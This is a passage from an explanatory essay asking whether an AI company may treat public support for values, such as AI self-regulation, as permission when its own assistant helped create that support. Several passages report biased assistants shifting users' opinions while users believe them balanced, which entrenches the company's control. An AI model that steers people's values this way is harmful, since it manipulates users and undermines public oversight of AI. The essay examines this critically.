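After disclosure, support for self-regulation loses nine of its 12 extra points, while support for eating less meat loses only one. If people who never had the assistant stayed at 30% after reading the same material, the arguments alone can't explain the drop for self-regulation. Most of the added support for self-regulation seems to have depended on people not knowing how they came to hold that view or not having considered the other side.

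However, the first value would still be the only candidate for self-justifying power if we swapped the figures in the last column. "AI companies should set their own rules" justifies the company's control over the assistant, and the company can use that control to influence how many people believe it. Suppose the company adopts any principle that at least 40% of the public supports. It would get the public's permission to make its own rules only because its product had raised support from 30% to 42%.

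Under the same policy, the company would also adopt "people should eat less meat", and the next assistant might spread that value further. But eating less meat doesn't mean accepting anyone's authority over AI, so feedback alone isn't enough to make power self-justifying. Like the grandfather's soup recipe, the value may be popular because of somebody's power without helping to preserve that power. Cattle farmers could still raise a different objection, that a software company has no business changing people's diets.

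The case would be less clear if the company also sold vegetarian burgers. The belief about meat would then make money for the company, and a critic would have to find out whether the company used that money to keep its control over AI.

The first value might not meet both of Aytac and Rossi's conditions. If a university's assistant, trained on the same public texts but without the company's later training, also moved people by 12 points, the texts would explain the change better than the company's power does. If parliament regulated AI companies whatever voters thought, believing in self-regulation would do little to preserve that power. Even if the value met both conditions, self-regulation could still be the best policy. The company would need to defend it with reasons other than its popularity, for example that outsiders can't write competent rules quickly enough.

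### What a defender of the company could say

The nurse's parents, teachers and newspapers shaped her values long before she had an assistant. Kanwal and Tran note that schools deliberately teach fairness and tolerance, and that public health campaigns try to change people's desire to smoke. If outside influence alone discredited a value, no consultation could ever count. But the critic's objection is narrower: the company treats an opinion that its own product helped to create as independent permission. Edelman and colleagues distinguish reconsidering what is important, in a way one would endorse on reflection, from drifting under pressure or manipulation. If the assistant changed the nurse's mind by teaching her something true, her new value is an example of the first.

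AI may even help people reflect. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about what mattered to them in divisive cases, such as advice about abortion. Participants then judged which values were wiser in each context. About 89% felt well represented, and about the same share thought the result was fair even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. Many said they had a better idea of what was important to them afterward.

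This counts against any general suspicion of values that people form with AI. But most users of the biased writing assistants also thought the assistants were balanced, so feeling clearer is not good evidence that someone is thinking better. A stronger test would be to have several chatbots with different leanings interview each person. If the nurse ended up with much the same values each time, the values probably came from her. Klingefjord and colleagues require that a resourceful third party should find it hard to influence the values people give. In a consultation about AI, the company that runs it should find this hard too.

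Soon everyone may have used AI, and even people who avoid it will talk to friends who don't. Suppose an assistant shifts its users' opinions by 12 points, and those users shift everyone else's by 4. Comparing the two groups would then show an effect of only 8 points. Researchers can still compare people whose assistants lean in different directions, or measure opinions just before and after a company changes its model. They can also look at older records, such as the 2023 votes that Huang and colleagues published. None of these methods would reveal a change that every assistant had produced in everyone before anybody kept records. We could still ask whether people keep the resulting value after hearing good arguments against it, but we couldn't say how common it would have been without AI.

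The critics use AI as well. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had a language model label the answers in their study by the values they mentioned. One human annotator saw the model's labels before finishing her own, and she reported that this had made her more alert to people who wanted an obedient AI. To check for this influence, a second annotator labeled a tenth of the answers without seeing the model's labels, and the two annotators agreed moderately well. As with Mannheim's problem, critics don't have to be free of all influence, as long as someone who doesn't share it can check their work.

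The most difficult objection comes from the view that values are correct if people would stably endorse them. If everyone who uses the assistant settles on self-regulation and stays with it, self-regulation may be right for them, however they came to value it.

Even on this view, people have to form their values well, and stability doesn't show that they did. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, an assistant makes its user's values more stable by pulling her back toward what she used to think. People may also keep a value because they never hear a good objection to it. If endorsement makes a value correct, a company that controls which objections people hear has some control over what counts as correct. That is more reason to examine how people came to endorse a value.

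But suppose the nurse learns exactly how the assistant influenced her, hears the strongest case for public regulation from people who have no stake in the company, and still thinks the engineers should make the rules. On this view, the origin of her value would no longer be a reason to reject it. The company could then count her answer, but not the answers of people who haven't had the same chance to reconsider.
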